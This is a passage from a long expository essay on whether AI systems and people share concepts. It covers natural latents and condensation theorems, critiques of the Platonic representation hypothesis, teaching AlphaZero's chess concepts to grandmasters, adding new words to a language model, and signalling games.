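More data can make this doubt small. Two bits will agree 90% of the time if each is a copy of a hidden fair bit and is wrong about 5% of the time. If each gauge sent five such copies an hour instead of one, the majority would be wrong only about once in 740 hours. Either gauge would then leave about 0.015 bits of doubt about the hidden bit, so any latent of Bob's that mediated perfectly would leave at most 0.03 bits. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything. Someone tosses it in two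 batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. Knowing the second result leaves an average of 0.058 bits of doubt about the first, almost all of it from coins that are very nearly fair.

Exact redundancy also rules out some useful concepts that affect each observable but can't be recovered from it. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a bathroom in which the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know whether the mirror is foggy, checking for goose pimples may tell you almost nothing more about the temperature, though you still don't know what the temperature is. A latent like this is called "stochastic". The obvious fix is to replace it with a coarser variable that you can tell from the mirror, such as whether the room is at a temperature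 that fogs mirrors.

Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in 2025 that such a repair always exists, but Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw in it. Harwood and Gillen also searched by computer and found no case in which the best repair had a total error more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic latent. In August 2026, Lorell used language models to help prove that a repair always exists with at most 1,771 times the original error, and a computer checked every step of the proof. Others soon reduced this factor to 96, but the bound is still useful only when the original error is tiny.

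None of this shows that learners will form natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell expect that they often will. A system that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel has reason to keep as little as possible, and a natural latent is the smallest mediator. A system that can't rely on any single input has reason to track whatever appears in all of its inputs. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that children learn words from a few examples, and that different neural networks seem to develop similar representations. These are good reasons to expect some convergence, but unlike the translation theorem, they are not proofs.

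### Condensation

A single natural latent has to explain everything the observables share, which it can't do when some observables share more than others. Suppose four gauges, two on each of two tributaries, each send three bits. The first bit shows whether it is raining across the valley and is the same at all four gauges. The second shows whether the dam on the gauge's tributary is releasing water and is the same at both gauges on that tributary. The third shows whether the gauge's own filter is blocked. Only the rain can be worked out from any single gauge, and it doesn't explain why two gauges on the same tributary have the same dam bit. So the four gauges have no natural latent, though the obvious concepts are rain, two dams and four filters.

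Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, introduced in 2025, handles cases like this one. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it using the analogy of an information desk. Clerks keep information in notebooks and tag each notebook with one or more of the questions visitors may ask. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to arrange the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

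In the mathematical version, the questions are variables X1 to Xn, and each notebook is a latent that contributes to some set of them. The latents that contribute to a variable must together determine it. For a set of questions Q, the *conditioned score* is the sum, over every latent that contributes to anything in Q, of

H(latent | all latents that contribute to those same variables and more),

where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record something. The conditioning is fair because the clerk has already fetched the broader notebooks and can use them to read the narrower ones. The score can never be less than H(X_Q), the entropy of the answers themselves, since the clerk has to be able to reconstruct them. A *perfect condensation* reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

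In the gauge example, all seven bits are fair and independent, so the cost of each arrangement is easy to calculate:

| How the bits are filed | One gauge | Two gauges on one tributary | All four gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one notebook | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| One notebook per gauge | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Rain, each dam and each filter separately | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Minimum possible | 3 | 4 | 7 |

A single notebook compresses the data best, but a clerk has to carry all of it to answer any question. Separate notebooks for each gauge repeat the information about the rain and the dams, so only the third arrangement is perfect. The two-part code described earlier differs mainly in that it rewards a short total description even if every question requires reading all of it.

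Clustering gives a more realistic example. Suppose 36 points on a plane form four clusters of the same shape, arranged in two groups of nearby clusters. If a model predicts each point from all the earlier ones, a question about the last point alone requires every latent. A model with separate latents for the groups, the cluster centres, the common shape and the random scatter of each point does much better, with a score close to the minimum for most sets of points. It isn't perfect, because one point gives only a rough estimate of its cluster's centre.

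### When two condensations agree

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem is about two agents who have both condensed the same variables well. In the perfect case, for any set of these variables, each agent's collection of all the latents that contribute to every variable in the set is a function of the other agent's collection.

The proof reuses the argument about mediators and redundant variables. In a perfect condensation, any one gauge on a tributary is enough to work out both the rain and the dam there. So if Alice has a perfect condensation, her rain and dam latents are functions of gauge 1, and therefore of Bob's latents that contribute to gauge 1. For the same reason, they are functions of Bob's latents that contribute to gauge 2. Perfect condensation also requires these two collections of Bob's latents to be independent given the latents they share. The shared latents therefore mediate between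 the two collections, and Alice's latents are redundant because either collection determines them. It follows that Bob's shared latents, the ones that contribute to both gauges, determine Alice's.

The theorem matches collections of latents because individual latents may not match. For example, Bob could replace the dam bit with one that records whether the dam and the rain are in the same state, both on or both off. His condensation would still be perfect, because he always fetches the rain notebook along with this one. But the new bit alone gives no information about Alice's dam. When the scores are imperfect, information may also have leaked into neighbouring latents. A more general version of the theorem allows for this by comparing a latent with a somewhat larger collection from the other model. The error depends on how far the latents depart from the required independence.

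Natural latents are a special case of condensation. Given a natural latent over several observables, one can build a condensation with at most twice the error by putting the latent at the top and each observable at the bottom. Conversely, in any good condensation, the latents that contribute to more than one observable together mediate between the observables, and this collection can be worked out from all the observables but one. In the example, rain and the two dams together explain everything that the gauges share, and they can be worked out from any three gauges. A natural latent must be recoverable from any *single* observable, so the collection qualifies only if no further structure is shared by just some of the observables. Gauges 1 and 2 meet this condition when taken alone, with rain and their own dam as the natural latent.

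Some sets of variables have no good condensation. Suppose two sluices are each open half the time, independently, and a lamp lights when exactly one is open. Any two of these three variables determine the third, but no two share any information. In a perfect condensation, a latent that contributes to two variables must be a function of each, and the only such function here is a constant. So each variable needs its own notebook, and answering a question about all three means reading three bits, although together the variables contain only two bits of information. Demski notes that in general even an approximately perfect condensation may not exist.

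Demski says that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's approach too objective, since it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world, and that Eisenstat wants a theory of what agents happen to have in common. But the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this wish, because a perfect condensation, where one exists, is as unique as a natural latent, apart from recodings like Bob's.

Demski also doubts whether condensation is a good model of thinking. It counts only how much information is retrieved and ignores the computation needed to use it, so a short notebook scores no worse even if a clerk may need a thousand years to decode it. The rules of the desk are also somewhat artificial. If clerks could decide for themselves which notebooks to fetch, they would retrieve the least by writing a separate compressed answer for each possible request, and they would have no reason to form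 shared concepts. Demski suggests counting how much is stored as well as how much is retrieved, which might give clerks a reason to form shared concepts even without the rules.

### What condensation still lacks

In 2026 Eisenstat set out what the theory still needs, starting with better conditions for agreement. His current candidate, almost perfect condensation, requires that there not be too many latents, that each be recoverable from any sufficiently large number of the observations it contributes to, and that the latents be approximately independent in the way the objectivity proof needs. If the latents also contribute to clearly different sets of observations, two agents' models that meet these conditions should match latent for latent. Without that last condition, each latent is still a function of a few of the other agent's latents.

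The standard example is a bag of biased dice. Someone rolls each die many times, and each observation is the sum of two rolls of different dice. With enough observations, the biases of the dice are an almost perfect condensation. Eisenstat calls the example artificial and would like others that show how the theory could find interesting concepts in real data.

The theorem is hard to apply to pictures. Suppose one latent gives the rough shape of a tree and another gives the details of a large branch. The theorem can match these latents between two observers only if the tree and the branch affect sufficiently different parts of the picture. But if the branch is a large part of the tree, someone who hasn't looked at the branch won't know the shape of the tree. So the theorem works only if the tree is much larger than the branch, and many real objects have parts of every size in between. The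 number of observations is also a poor measure of how informative they are. A hundred points close together reveal less about the outline of a lake than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests measuring how well the points cover the region instead, but he would also like a reason for choosing one such measure, since two agents might choose differently.

His example of a random walk shows a different kind of problem. Suppose the level of a river rises or falls by one centimetre every hour at random. Alice divides the day at noon. Given the noon level, the morning's levels and the afternoon's are independent, so the noon level is a sensible latent. Bob divides the day at eleven, and his latent is just as good for his division. But the level at eleven leaves one bit of uncertainty about the level at noon. If both keep dividing the day into smaller parts, Alice can recover each of her latents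 fairly well from a few of Bob's, and he can recover his from a few of hers, but their concepts don't correspond one to one. One-to-one translation may be too much to expect for processes like this, even between two agents with excellent concepts. Eisenstat raises the same question about magnets near their critical temperature, which form patches within patches at every scale, and which physicists describe with more than one scheme of averaged variables.

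There is also an unfinished version of condensation for fixed strings of symbols, with no probability distribution over them. Gillen describes a difficulty with it in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*. Suppose the data are a random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. Ideally, a top notebook would record the 70%, and each bit would have its own short notebook. An efficient code for the whole string uses about 0.88 bits per symbol, but no separate notebook can be shorter than one bit, so knowing the 70% doesn't make the notebooks any shorter. The model either drops this information or puts the bits into groups, which means more must be read to answer a question about a single bit. A possible fix is for the top notebook to assign probabilities to the others, and to score each by its probability instead of its length.

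### Theorems that assume a true set of concepts

Statisticians have an older way to study whether learners will agree. They assume that certain latents generated the data, and ask whether a learner with unlimited data could recover them. If so, the latents are *identifiable*, and any two learners who fit the same kind of model will recover the same ones.

The concepts behind a learner's data are often not identifiable, meaning that more than one set fits the data equally well. Suppose rain and snowmelt are independent, each with the same bell-shaped (normal) distribution, and that one gauge measures their sum and another their difference. The two readings are also independent and normally distributed. A learner who sees only the gauges can't tell whether they mix two hidden causes or each have their own, and infinitely many other mixtures fit just as well. If rain and snowmelt share any other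 distribution, the readings are no longer independent, and the learner can recover the two causes except for their order and scale.

Another approach compares different classes of examples. Standard theorems of this kind need more than twice as many classes as there are latent variables to recover. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) avoids this requirement and assumes very little about how concepts produce observations. Instead, it requires the classes to differ suitably in which concepts they involve. If nothing in any class distinguishes a concept from the others, observation alone won't identify it.

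Several theorems apply to language models. *I Predict Therefore I Am* is the title of one paper, published in 2025, which assumes that hidden concepts generate both a text and its next word. If possible next words are diverse enough, then what the model learns to compute from a text x is approximately

f(x) = A · log p(c | x),

where p(c | x) lists the probability of each combination of concepts given the text, and A is an unknown matrix. Two models that satisfy the conditions may have different matrices, so their internal numbers can look unrelated even though, if the matrices are invertible, a single linear map translates one into the other. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) adds the condition that the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts. The formula then breaks up into a mixture of terms for the individual concepts, which one can try to separate.

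*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reaches a stronger result by making stronger assumptions. It arranges concepts in layers above the text and shows that a learner can recover each concept up to a relabelling of its values. It assumes that each layer is an exact function of the one below, so a learner that has recovered the first layer can treat it as data and recover the next in the same way. It also assumes that no two concepts have exactly the same neighbours, because the learner could not tell them apart.

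The requirement that the text determine the concepts is close to the redundancy condition. But an identifiability theorem also assumes that the data came from a set of concepts of a particular form, which may well be false of ordinary text. Wentworth and Lorell don't assume this and instead compare two models that predict equally well.

### Agreeing on what to observe

Natural latents and condensation still require the agents to share a list of observables and to divide their observations in the same way. In the case of the two gauges and one dam, Alice divides the four bits by gauge, into (S, A) and (S, B). Suppose Bob divides them by subject, with the two reports about the dam in one variable and the two about the filters in the other. These variables are independent, so his natural latent is a constant. He has the same data and probabilities as Alice, but his division gives him no reason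 to form the concept of a release.

How the observations are divided into variables also affects how good an approximate latent is. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell get a poor bound by treating each roll as a separate observable and a much better one by comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500. They assume that the agents can agree on some suitable division. Eisenstat avoids calling his starting variables "observables" because, as Demski explains, splitting observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. The variables may be concepts that the agents already hold, in which case the theorem explains how agents who share some concepts come to share new ones.

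The agents must also agree on their predictions, but only about the observables in question. An AI system far better than people at most things might still predict some observables no better than people do. But the theorem is less robust to small differences in predictions than to small failures of mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell know of ways around this in some versions of the theory, but not in general.

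Suppose the regulator and the AI monitoring system make the same predictions about the oxygen at the bridge and at the weir. If the regulator's concept of a sewage spill is natural over those readings, and the AI system's twelve numbers account for how the readings are related, then those numbers determine whether there has been a spill, and the regulator could in principle find the concept in them. But the seventh number may depend on sensors that the regulator doesn't have, or on something that shows up at only one place, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that the regulator can express it. The farmer and the angler would first have to agree on something they could both observe, since one watches the flow in August and the other counts trout.

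## Whether people and AI systems share concepts, and how they teach each other new ones

The theorems about natural latents and condensation give conditions under which two learners' concepts must match. To find out how far existing AI systems share concepts with each other or with people, researchers have to examine the systems' internal representations. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers, which is its representation of that input. Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because one may use 768 numbers and the other 4,096, and the third number in one has no particular relation to the third in the other. Instead, they give both networks the same items and check whether items with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

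### Scoring the similarity of two representations

A common score, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, compares the k items closest to each item in the first network with the k closest in the second. The score is the fraction of these neighbours that the two networks share, averaged over all items, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that one AI system reads the river's sensors and another reads the angler's diary. To keep things simple, let each represent a day by a single number:

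| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor system | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Diary system | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 13 |

With k = 2, Monday's neighbours are Tuesday and Wednesday in both systems. The other days' neighbours also match, so the score is 1. With k = 1, Monday's nearest neighbour is Tuesday in the sensor system but Wednesday in the diary system. The nearest neighbours of Tuesday and Wednesday also differ, and only the last three days match, so the score is 0.5. Both systems separate the first half of the week from the second, but they differ in which of the early days are most alike.

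Some overlap happens by chance. If one system's days were in random order, the expected score for n items would be k/(n − 1), which is 0.4 here for k = 2 and 0.2 for k = 1. Another popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole table of similarities between items. When each item has only one number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. Here CKA is 0.95, because swapping two nearby days barely changes the overall pattern. The same two systems can therefore score 0.5, 0.95 or 1, depending on how they are compared.

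A high score doesn't show that two systems have the same concept. If the early days were both wet and cold, a system that tracked only rain and one that tracked only temperature could get a perfect score. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also argues that similar internal structure does not establish that two models represent the same thing. A high score also doesn't show that the systems use their representations in the same way. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that two simple two-layer networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations. Representation and function are more closely linked in networks that must keep working when their internal settings are slightly disturbed, because these networks need representations suited to the task.

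### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on such scores. It proposes that neural networks with different training goals and different kinds of data are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with images and text as the shadows.

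Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while the representations of weak models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures.

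They suggested several reasons for this. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend to prefer simple solutions. They also gave a proof for an idealised world, in which a learner treats two observations a and b as similar if they occur together more often than chance would predict:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

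Suppose rain and brown water each occur on 20% of days, and both occur on 16%. If they were independent, both would occur on 4% of days. They occur together four times as often as that, so their similarity, the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, is log₂ 4 = 2. Now suppose every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Two pictures then occur together as often as their captions do, so a learner that sees only pictures and a learner that sees only captions end up with the same similarities.

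The proof depends heavily on this one-to-one match, which means each kind of observation contains everything there is to know. A natural latent only requires each observation to reveal the latent variable. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations are less complete, since no photograph can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect models with incomplete observations to agree only to the extent that those observations share information.

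Huh and colleagues also reported that the highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16. That is clearly above chance, which would give about 0.01 with 1,024 pairs and k = 10. But on average, the two models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. The researchers left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

### Broad categories and fine distinctions

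Critics first questioned the trend towards greater similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. Scores such as CKA rise when the representations contain more numbers, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so models with more layers are more likely to get a high score by chance.

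To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole search many times, and used the shuffled scores to set a new zero. For example, if 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, though not on the distances between them, which they called the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

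Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may all be other vehicles because there is nothing closer to choose. With millions of pictures, the nearest items might be cars seen from the same angle for a vision model, but captions about the same make of car for a language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between a vision model's and a language model's ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the number of items rose from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap fell much less for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models. When k grew in proportion to the number of items, the score stayed stable. In the example of the six days on the river, the systems likewise agree completely about each day's two nearest neighbours but only half the time about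 the nearest one.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. Among the recent ones, those with higher scores on reasoning benchmarks were no longer more similar to vision models as the earlier trend predicted, though the trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction. Longer captions increased the similarity, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. This suggests that missing detail explains only part of the difference between the two kinds of model, and that they also organise the details differently.

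You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. To compare global relations, they linked all the items in each model into the tree with the shortest total length, then counted the links the two trees shared. The overlap increased with the models' ability, but the trend flattened when they also required shared links to have similar lengths. These trees may, however, contain less global information than they seem to. In the sensor system's tree for the six days, four of the five links join a day to its nearest neighbour, and only the link from Wednesday to Thursday connects the two halves of the week. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared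 between vision and language models.

Shi and colleagues think that these studies disagree largely because they use tests of different strength. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on all neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can subtract too much from larger models' scores, because it applies to the best match between any two layers. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), but it didn't reverse the trend when Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance. So it is still unclear whether models are converging on distances. There is fairly good evidence that models share broad categories, but poor evidence that vision and language models share fine distinctions.

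Models that represent a question similarly may still answer it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families. They divided each model's layers at the first point where the model's representation could be used to predict whether its answer would be correct. The average CKA, a measure of how similar two models' representations are, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Models were also slightly more similar on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics.

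Untrained models with random settings had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with only 0.612 for trained models, which weakens the case for treating high scores as evidence of learning. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' architecture. Some of it may also be the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe, since there were only 800 problems and a typical representation contains thousands of numbers.

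### Human-made data

Even where models do agree, they may agree because they learned from the same human sources. People wrote the text used to train language models and took the photographs used to train vision models, usually of things that interested them. Many language models have also learned from the same web pages. On this view, the models are converging on a human picture of the world, and a learner with different sources could form different concepts.

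Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested this by training pairs of small models on datasets with a chosen amount of overlap. In another experiment, both models saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but the overlap between their tasks varied. For example, one model might name the shape and the other the digit, or both might name the shape, digit and colour. Models with more overlap in either data or tasks had more similar representations, and overlap in both had the strongest effect. Shared data is therefore part of the explanation, but we can't tell from these experiments how large a part it plays in the biggest models.

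Scientific models are a useful comparison because many of them learn from neither photographs nor web text. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as a string of letters and others as the positions of its atoms in space, yet the most similar pairs across these two groups scored higher on similarity than any reported pairing of a vision model with a language model. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately were more similar to the best-performing model.

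But the training data influenced the representations more than the architecture did. When Edamadaka and colleagues tested models on structures very different from those in their training data, nearly all of them produced similar representations that contained little information. In such cases, a high similarity score means that the models are missing the same information.

Even this scientific data comes from simulations and instruments that people designed, so it doesn't fully answer the objection. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) defends the idea of a shared reality partly by comparing models with very different training data. It also concedes that nobody has fully separated the effect of shared data from the effect of a shared world.

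If the aim is only to communicate with people, the cause may not matter much. An AI system that learned the concept of a trout from human writing still has the concept. The cause matters more for a system like the river monitor, which learned its twelve numbers from forty sensors, without any written descriptions of rivers.

### Human categories and machine clusters

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two AI systems may also agree on a distinction that people can't adequately describe. Researchers have to compare machines with people directly to find out whether machines share human categories.

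In 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models' categories with people's, using data that psychologists had collected in the 1970s. The data covered about a thousand everyday items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, along with people's judgements of how typical each item was of its category. Shani and colleagues grouped various models' representations of the words for these items into clusters. The clusters matched the human categories much better than chance, but the models reproduced the typicality judgements less well.

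Shani and colleagues then scored each set of categories by combining its complexity with how spread out the items in each category were. This is close to the trade-off that Zaslavsky and colleagues used for colour words. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues concluded that language models compress more aggressively than people, who keep distinctions that are useful for other reasons, such as reasoning in different situations.

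The first finding is more convincing than the second. Shani and colleagues measured how spread out the items in each category were in the models' own representations. The clustering method had already searched those representations for tight groups, so human categories were bound to do worse by that measure. When Zaslavsky and colleagues measured human colour vocabularies in a space based on human vision, they found that the vocabularies came close to the best possible. People may compress their experience as well as language models do, but in a different space.

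### Whether a neural network has an ontology

All of these comparisons assume that a neural network has concepts to compare. In a common picture of thinking, a system first describes its input using its concepts and then reasons with them. If O is the first stage and R is the second, the system's response to an input x is R(O(x)).

A sceptic can object that the dozens of layers in a typical network all do much the same kind of calculation, and nothing marks where O ends and R begins. Dividing the network after the tenth layer gives one ontology, and dividing it after the twentieth may give another that doesn't translate into the first. Or perhaps no division leaves anything resembling reasoning with concepts, and the network just contains many partial abstractions at different depths.

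One reply is that an ontology doesn't have to be a separate stage. Even a sensor that switches on above a certain brightness distinguishes light from dark. On this view, a network's ontology is how it divides up its model of the world, and that division can be spread over many layers. Defenders also say they are mainly concerned with future AI agents, which may have clearer models of the world than today's networks.

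The reply shows that a network can have concepts without having two stages. But the sceptic is right that the answer may depend on where in the network we look. Usama and Chang's models looked very similar in their earlier layers and very different in their later ones, so it makes little sense to ask whether two of them share an ontology without specifying the layers. Usama and Chang also trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's representations whether that model's answers were correct. When they applied it to a second model's representations, it predicted whether that model's answers were correct only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome. It also helps to check that a supposed concept affects what the network does. When they removed the information about correctness from the models' representations, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed.

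### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. This makes it a good place to look for concepts that people don't have. In a 2025 study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

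Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal representation of chess positions. If z is the list of numbers that represents a position, and v is the concept's list of weights, then v · z measures how strongly the position shows the concept. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations of the game. To find the weights, they compared the continuation it chose with worse ones from the same search, and looked for weights that gave higher scores to positions in the chosen continuation. Many sets of weights can do this, so they favoured those with few non-zero weights, which are more likely to isolate a single idea. The resulting concept is something like a plan, because it separates a good sequence of moves from a bad one.

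Most directions found in this way won't be useful to anyone, so Schut and colleagues then checked whether each concept could help a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose the wrong moves in positions that showed the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the training helped the student choose the same moves as the stronger version.

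They also wanted concepts that were new to people, so they compared AlphaZero's representations of positions from its own games with its representations of positions from human games. For each set, they found the main directions in which the representations varied. They kept a concept if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from the same number of directions in human games. For instance, if the representations from human games varied along only two directions, and those from AlphaZero's games also varied along a third, a concept that pointed along the third would count as new. This is an indirect test of novelty, because a grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely have a chance to use it.

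Four top grandmasters took part in the final stage. They first looked for the best moves in positions that showed the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally tried new positions that showed the same concepts. They were given only examples, with no verbal definitions. All four did better on the final set than on the first.

The study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts rather than from practice or getting used to the kind of puzzle. A grandmaster who finds the right move may also have learned a different idea from the one AlphaZero uses. Still, the study shows that people can study a machine's concept without having a name for it, and that a weaker machine can help them choose which concepts to study.

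The grandmasters also had the advantage of sharing a board, a set of rules and a list of legal moves with AlphaZero. Suppose the AI monitoring system tried to teach the regulator its seventh number by showing examples of days when the number was high. The regulator could learn the concept only if those days had something in common that the regulator could also observe. (Getting an AI system to report what it knows in human terms, when people can't check the answer, is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.)

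### Adding a word to a language model

Groups of language models can settle on names among themselves, but people can also give a model a new word directly. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They added one new word to the model's vocabulary, trained its embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word in the model) and left everything else in the model unchanged.

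The researchers started the new word's embedding as a copy of the embedding of an existing word that had little to do with the concept, such as "single" or "accurate". They then added a request such as "Give me a ~ answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in place of the tilde. Each question came with one answer that showed the concept and one that didn't, and training adjusted the embedding to make answers that showed the concept more likely. For each of seven simple concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers, they used 700 questions three times each, making 2,100 training examples.

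They tested each word on 100 new questions and measured how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual answers and the training answers. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, which brought the average down to about two sentences. The average across the seven concepts was 92%, and the lowest result was 36%, for long answers.

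Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what its new words meant. To check each explanation, they replaced the new word in the prompt with it and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. Longer explanations, which another model compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed an average of 83% of the gap. The most common single-word synonym for each new word closed an average of only 25%.

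In an earlier, informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for its "single sentence" word. Asking for "a lack answer" would probably just confuse people, but it shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened the median answer of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. At least in this case, two AI systems from the same company used an English word in a way that people don't.

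These synonyms don't always reflect what the model has learned. The embeddings for "wrong answer" and for using the word "like" a lot both began as copies of the embedding for "single". The model's synonyms for "wrong answer" included "small", "tiny" and "little". Its synonyms for the "like" concept were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and none of them closed more than 5% of the gap. In such cases, the model seems to be describing the word that training started from, so it's important to test even a fluent explanation by using it.

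In most of these experiments, people taught the model a concept they already had. In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues came closer to naming a concept that belongs to a machine. They trained a new word to mean an answer to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People have no everyday word for this property and can't easily judge it. When the researchers used the new word to ask for such answers, 67% qualified, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead.

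About 63% of the answers to the new word were also short, so the model may have partly learned that shorter answers are more probable. But when Hewitt and colleagues asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short. With the new words, 24% of the answers still qualified as probable, compared with 11% with examples. The word therefore seems to mean more than "short", though it works much less well in combination than alone.

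## How groups settle on words and categories by interacting

When Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma a new word, they had already decided what it should mean. Two learners can also end up with a meaningful word that nobody designed if they repeat whatever worked before. Similarly, people who start with different categories can come to share the same ones because they keep having to understand each other. The theorems about natural latents assume data with a structure that every good learner would find. Models of this process don't, but most assume that learners gain something by agreeing.

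### Two flags with no agreed meaning

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to explain how signals could acquire meanings without a prior agreement. Suppose a gatekeeper upstream can see whether the river is high or low, but a farmer downstream cannot. The gatekeeper raises a red or blue flag. The farmer sees the flag and opens or closes the irrigation intake, which should be closed when the river is high and open when it is low. Both score 1 if the farmer acts correctly and 0 otherwise.

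Two conventions always succeed, and the payoffs favour neither. Red can mean "low" and blue "high", or the other way round. The players could also end up without a convention. If the gatekeeper ignores the river and the farmer ignores the flags, they succeed half the time, and neither can do better by changing alone.

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal*, studied players who learn this game by drawing balls from urns. The gatekeeper has one urn for each state of the river, each starting with a red ball and a blue ball. The farmer has one urn for each flag, each starting with an "open" ball and a "close" ball. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. Each then adds another ball of the same kind to that urn, but only if the round was a success.

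At the start, the chance of success is 0.5. The first four rounds might go like this:

| Round | River | Flag | Intake | Result | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Red | Open | Success | 0.51 |
| 2 | High | Red | Open | Failure | 0.51 |
| 3 | High | Blue | Closed | Success | 0.56 |
| 4 | Low | Red | Open | Success | 0.59 |

The gatekeeper's "low" urn now has three red balls and one blue, and the "high" urn has two blue and one red. Red has begun to mean "low", but only because of a lucky draw in the first round. If the players had instead succeeded ten times in each state, always using this convention, their chance of success would be about 85%. With a hundred successes in each state, it would be 98%.

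Argiento and colleagues proved that if the two states are equally likely, the players' success rate approaches 100% with probability one, and they settle on each convention half the time. The players don't get stuck because any small correlation between flag and river tends to grow. This can be seen by comparing two products. One is the number of red balls in the "high" urn times the number of blue balls in the "low" urn, and the other is the product of the remaining two numbers. The products are equal at the start and stay equal whenever the flags carry no information about the river. After round 4 they are 1 and 6. Once they differ, further rounds push them further apart on average.

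Populations can reach a convention in a similar way without individual learning. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) considers strategies that spread by reproduction or imitation, and that spread faster the more their payoff exceeds the average. If 60% of farmers open the intake when they see red, gatekeepers who use red for "low" succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, so using red for "low" spreads. Almost every starting mixture ends in one of the two conventions.

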